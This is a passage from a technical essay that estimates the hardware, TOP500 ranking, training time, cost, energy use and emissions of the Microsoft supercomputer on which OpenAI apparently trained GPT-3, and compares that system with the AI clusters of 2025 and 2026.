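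The DALL-E paper does not name the cluster used for training, so it is unclear whether the 16 GB GPUs were part of the 2020 system. If they were, at least a tenth of that system's GPUs were in servers that differed from the NDv2. If they were in another cluster, OpenAI had access to a second large group of V100 servers, and the paper gives no information about the first. Microsoft's exclusive cloud rights make Azure the likely location, but OpenAI could have used Azure machines outside the 2020 system. The GPT-3 paper and Russinovich's slide give no memory size. The DALL-E paper therefore weakens the assumption that any V100 server OpenAI used on Azure must have been an NDv2, but it does not rule out the NDv2 for GPT-3.

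### The racing-car comparison

Microsoft has discussed the NDv2 and OpenAI's supercomputer together at least once, in the August 2020 post that announced the A100 servers. Microsoft said its work on large clusters was improving Azure for all customers, gave the NDv2 as an example, and compared the process to the way motor racing technology reaches ordinary cars. Scott had made a similar comparison to Formula 1 at Build.

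In this comparison, the NDv2 is the ordinary car. Microsoft presented it as a product of its supercomputing work and did not describe it as part of OpenAI's machine. The comparison is compatible with two different servers that share technology, and it would be a strange way to describe a supercomputer built from the NDv2 itself. But it is weak evidence about the exact parts in OpenAI's system, because it comes from marketing copy and the work it referred to included clusters that Microsoft had built for its own language models.

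The comparison also implies that the supercomputer came before the product, which the companies' dates do not clearly support. At Microsoft's Build conference in 2024, Russinovich said that the company had built its first supercomputer for OpenAI "back in 2019". Data Center Dynamics quoted Scott as saying at the same event, "In 2020, we built our first AI supercomputer for OpenAI." Both could be roughly right. GeekWire's report on the Musk trial put the system's completion within six months of the July 2019 deal, or by about January 2020, so construction could have started in 2019 and finished in 2020.

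Microsoft previewed the NDv2 in November 2019, after the BERT trial, so it was developing the product and OpenAI's system at the same time and could have applied lessons from either one to the other. The short schedule is modest evidence that the two shared a design. Six months is little time to develop a new server and install more than a thousand of them, so Microsoft probably adapted hardware it was already buying or testing. That could have been the NDv2 with extra network cards, or another V100 server that Microsoft never offered to the public.

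## What can be calculated about the system and GPT-3

Microsoft's three hardware figures and the GPT-3 paper are enough to check the top-five claim, estimate how long GPT-3 took to train, and work out how a cluster of NDv2s would have performed on the same training run.

### The top-five claim

In the Linpack test behind the TOP500, a computer solves a very large set of equations using 64-bit (double-precision) numbers. A V100 can do at most about 7.8 trillion double-precision operations a second, so 10,000 of them have a peak of 78 petaFLOP/s (one petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion operations a second), though machines score well below their peak on the test.

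The table shows the efficiency (score divided by peak) of six V100 supercomputers and applies it to OpenAI's system. The figures for HPC5 and Dammam-7 come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2020) and the rest from TOP500's *November 2019* (2019).

| V100 system | Score (petaFLOP/s) | Peak (petaFLOP/s) | Efficiency | OpenAI's system at that efficiency (petaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lassen | 18.2 | 23.1 | 79% | 62 |
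| Sierra | 94.6 | 125.7 | 75% | 59 |
| Summit | 148.6 | 200.8 | 74% | 58 |
| HPC5 | 35.5 | 51.7 | 69% | 53 |
| ABCI | 19.9 | 32.6 | 61% | 48 |
| Dammam-7 | 22.4 | 55.4 | 40% | 32 |

When Microsoft made its claim in May 2020, the November 2019 list was the latest. China's Tianhe-2A was fourth with 61.4 petaFLOP/s, and Frontera, at the University of Texas, was fifth with 23.5. Most of the estimates fall between the two, and the highest is level with Tianhe-2A. OpenAI's system would have missed fifth place only if its efficiency had been below about 30%, worse than any machine in the table. Scaling down from Sierra gives a similar answer without relying on the peak. Sierra's 17,280 V100s averaged about 5.5 trillion FLOP/s each, so 10,000 would reach about 55 petaFLOP/s.

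These estimates leave out the system's 285,000 CPU cores. At Frontera's score per core, these would add about 15 petaFLOP/s, perhaps enough for fourth place but not for third, where the score was 93 petaFLOP/s. The Register also guessed fourth or fifth at the time, using the peak speeds of the listed machines.

The claim is therefore credible, although Microsoft never submitted a score. It was soon out of date, because Tianhe-2A had slipped to fifth by the June 2020 list (TOP500, 2020), so a score in the 50s would have ranked sixth.

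The ranking does not help to identify the server. Dammam-7, the least efficient machine in the table, has 100 Gb/s InfiniBand, and 10,000 V100s running at the same efficiency would still have ranked fifth. Microsoft's claim could therefore have been true of a cluster of NDv2s or of one with a faster network.

### Why GPT-3 had to span several servers

GPT-3's 350 GB of parameters are already too much for the GPUs of one NDv2, and training needs far more memory. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, a paper from Microsoft, break down the memory for the usual method, which combines 16-bit arithmetic with Adam. Each parameter needs 16 bytes:

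- 2 bytes for the parameter itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter
- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam uses to set the size of each correction

For 175 billion parameters, that makes 2.8 TB, which would fill the GPUs of 11 NDv2s, or of 22 servers with eight 16 GB V100s each. The real minimum is higher because the GPUs also have to store activations, the intermediate results of each layer. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that these take about 60 GB for a 100-billion-parameter model processing 32 examples, even with a technique that discards most of them and recalculates them later.

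OpenAI split GPT-3 both within and between its layers. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) recommends splitting each layer among the GPUs inside a server, where NVLink is available, and placing different layers on different servers. This is because GPUs that share a layer need two all-reduces in its forward pass and two in its backward pass, whereas a server that holds its own group of layers only has to pass its results to the next server.

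GPT-3 has 96 layers and processes text in sequences of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). The activations for one sequence at the boundary between two layers take up about 50 MB, and passing them to the next server takes 4 ms over a 100 Gb/s link. If each layer were instead split between two servers, they would need 384 all-reduces of that size for each sequence. By the ring formula, each server would send 19 GB, which takes about 1.5 seconds at 100 Gb/s and 0.4 seconds at 400 Gb/s.

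Rajbhandari and colleagues saw this effect when they split the layers of a 40-billion-parameter model across two DGX-2 servers. Each V100 reached about 5 trillion FLOP/s, less than 5% of its peak. With their own software, which kept each layer inside one server, they trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 400 V100s at more than 38 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. Their servers had 800 Gb/s of network bandwidth for 16 GPUs, or 50 Gb/s per GPU. OpenAI's system also had 50 Gb/s per GPU if its servers held eight GPUs each, while the NDv2 had 12.5 Gb/s per GPU.

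### How long the training took

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. For each token, a parameter takes part in about six operations: a multiplication and an addition on the way forward, and twice as many on the way back. The total is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and OpenAI's published figure is 3.14 × 10²³. The training time follows from the number of GPUs and the speed each one sustains:

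time = total FLOP / (number of GPUs × FLOP/s per GPU)

Estimates differ mainly in the speed they assume. The best-supported value comes from *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), a study by researchers at Google and Berkeley. OpenAI told them that a V100 ran GPT-3 at 24.6 trillion FLOP/s, about a fifth of the chip's 16-bit peak of 125 trillion.

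| Estimate | Speed per V100 (trillion FLOP/s) | Basis for the speed | Time on one V100 | Time on 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Carbontracker* (2020) | 130 | Peak of the fastest V100 model | 77 years | 2.8 days |
| Narayanan and colleagues | About 35 | Worked back from their total of 288 years | 288 years | 10.5 days |
| Lambda | 28 | Twice the 32-bit peak | 355 years | 13 days |
| Patterson and colleagues | 24.6 | OpenAI's measurement | 405 years | 14.8 days |

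*OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, which the GPU rental company Lambda published soon after the GPT-3 paper, gives a widely quoted estimate of the training cost. Li had no measured speed to use, so he doubled the V100's theoretical 32-bit speed of 14 trillion FLOP/s to allow for 16-bit numbers. He left out the chip's specialized matrix circuits because they rarely deliver their full advantage. The resulting 28 trillion FLOP/s was 14% above the speed OpenAI later reported. At Lambda's price of $1.50 per GPU-hour, the estimated 355 GPU-years of training would cost $4.6 million. Using OpenAI's measured speed raises the cost to $5.3 million, and also using the NDv2's list price of about $2.75 per GPU-hour raises it to nearly $10 million. None of these figures shows what OpenAI paid.

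The 14.8-day estimate could also be too low. To save memory, engineers often recalculate activations during training, which adds about a third to the arithmetic. The published total of 3.14 × 10²³ operations excludes this repeated work. If OpenAI's figure of 24.6 trillion operations per second per GPU included it, the run would have taken nearly 20 days on 10,000 GPUs.

### Energy and emissions

Patterson and colleagues also estimated GPT-3's electricity use at 1,287 MWh and its emissions at 552 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, a measure that includes other greenhouse gases. Both figures can be calculated from the inputs below.

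| Input | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Total computation | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | The GPT-3 paper |
| Speed per GPU | 24.6 trillion FLOP/s | OpenAI |
| Power per GPU, with its share of the server | 330 W | OpenAI |
| Data centre overhead | 10% on top of the computing equipment | OpenAI |
| Number of GPUs | 10,000 | An NVIDIA press release |
| Emissions per kWh | 0.429 kg | US average for 2020 |

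Running 10,000 GPUs at 330 W for 14.8 days uses about 1,170 MWh, and data center overhead brings this to 1,287 MWh. At 0.429 tonnes of CO2 equivalent per MWh, that produces 552 tonnes, about as much as a full-size passenger jet emits on three round trips between San Francisco and New York.

Some inputs are more reliable than others. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, supplied the speed, power and overhead in a private communication, so outsiders cannot check them, but he was well placed to know. The emissions figure is weaker because the researchers did not know which grid supplied the data centre. Google's US sites in the same study used grids that emitted 0.20 to 0.48 kg per kWh, which would put GPT-3's emissions between about 260 and 615 tonnes.

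The number of GPUs is the weakest input. Patterson and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA's press release "suggests" 10,000, and that they used this figure because they needed a number for their table. The number does not affect the energy, since half as many GPUs would run for twice as long. Their paper is good evidence for the energy GPT-3 used, but it is not further evidence that OpenAI trained the model on the whole supercomputer.

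The estimate also covers only the final run of the largest model. Brown and colleagues trained seven smaller versions on the same number of tokens, which would add about 14% to the computation. Including failed runs, experiments and the manufacture of the hardware would raise the estimate further.

### Training on fewer GPUs

Since Brown and colleagues used only part of a cluster, the run probably took longer than 14.8 days. In the table, the number of GPUs varies while the speed stays at the value OpenAI measured.

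| GPUs | Servers with eight GPUs | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 14.8 days |
| 5,000 | 625 | 30 days |
| 1,000 | 125 | 148 days |
| 800 (the largest NDv2 cluster offered at launch) | 100 | 185 days |

The dates make the 185-day run in the last row almost impossible. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in late May 2020, so the run would have had to start by late November 2019, just after Microsoft previewed the NDv2, and would have left no time to test the model. If the supercomputer was ready in January 2020, as GeekWire's report implies, and OpenAI had about 100 days for training, it needed at least 1,500 GPUs at the measured speed. OpenAI almost certainly used a larger cluster than Microsoft offered its customers, whatever servers the cluster contained.

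There were also reasons not to use all 10,000. OpenAI updated GPT-3 after every 3.2 million tokens, or about 1,560 sequences, and the more copies of the model there are, the fewer sequences each one gets. That is a problem when a model's layers are on different servers, because the later servers have nothing to do until the first results reach them, and the earlier ones finish first. Narayanan and colleagues give the idle time, as a fraction of the time spent computing, as:

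idle time = (p − 1) / m

Here p is the number of stages the model is divided into, and m is the number of pieces each copy's share of the batch is divided into. If each copy of GPT-3 occupied 16 servers, with six layers on each, and processed one sequence at a time, 10,000 GPUs would hold 78 copies with 20 sequences each. The GPUs would then be idle for 43% of the total time, compared with 27% for 5,000 GPUs and about 5% for 800. OpenAI did not publish its layout, and better scheduling can reduce the idle time, but doubling the number of GPUs would probably not have halved the training time.

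### The effect of the NDv2's network

OpenAI measured 24.6 trillion FLOP/s on its own system, so that speed already reflects the time its GPUs spent waiting for the network. An NDv2 cluster would probably have been slower, and the same 16-server layout gives a rough idea of how much.

Each server holds a sixteenth of the model, with 22 GB of gradients, and must combine these with the gradients from the matching server in every other copy, an operation called an all-reduce. With 78 copies, the ring formula implies that each server sends 43 GB per training step. That takes 0.9 seconds at 400 Gb/s and 3.5 seconds at 100 Gb/s. A step on 10,000 GPUs lasts about 13.6 seconds at the measured speed, so the slower link would lengthen it noticeably. On 800 GPUs, a step lasts about 170 seconds, and the all-reduce matters much less.

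The last row below uses the 3.5 GB/s implied by Tang and colleagues' tests on a V100 cluster with the NDv2's type of link.

| Network per server | 10,000 GPUs | 800 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s, at full speed | 14.8 days | 185 days |
| 100 Gb/s, at full speed | 18 days | 187 days |
| 100 Gb/s, delivering 3.5 GB/s | 27 days | 195 days |

These figures assume that the GPUs stop computing during the all-reduce. Engineers can overlap some of the computing with the all-reduce, which would shrink the differences, but the figures also leave out the activations passed between servers, which would widen them. A large NDv2 cluster could have trained GPT-3, though its slow network would have added days or perhaps two weeks. That would have been a good reason for Microsoft to give OpenAI something faster, but it does not prove that Microsoft did.

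The measured speed does not establish how fast the network was either. Rajbhandari and colleagues' results ranged from 5 to more than 38 trillion FLOP/s on the same type of server, depending on the software and how they split the model. OpenAI's 24.6 trillion falls within that range and could have come from a fast network with ordinary software or a slower one with better software.

### Compared with the systems of 2025 and 2026

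At 330 W per GPU, the 10,000 V100s and their servers drew about 3.3 MW, not counting cooling or the servers without GPUs. The largest AI data centre in November 2026, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, has about 1,037 MW of computing equipment, over 300 times as much, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). GPU counts are a less reliable measure of growth. The cluster that Microsoft announced for OpenAI's work in October 2025 has just over 4,600 of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs, fewer than half as many GPUs as the 2020 system, though Microsoft plans to install hundreds of thousands across its data centres. Each GB300 has an 800 Gb/s connection to other racks, twice the speed Microsoft reported for an entire GPU server in 2020. A single rack of 72 GB300s has a peak of 1,440 petaFLOP/s with 4-bit numbers, compared with 1,250 petaFLOP/s for all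 10,000 V100s with the 16-bit numbers then used for training.
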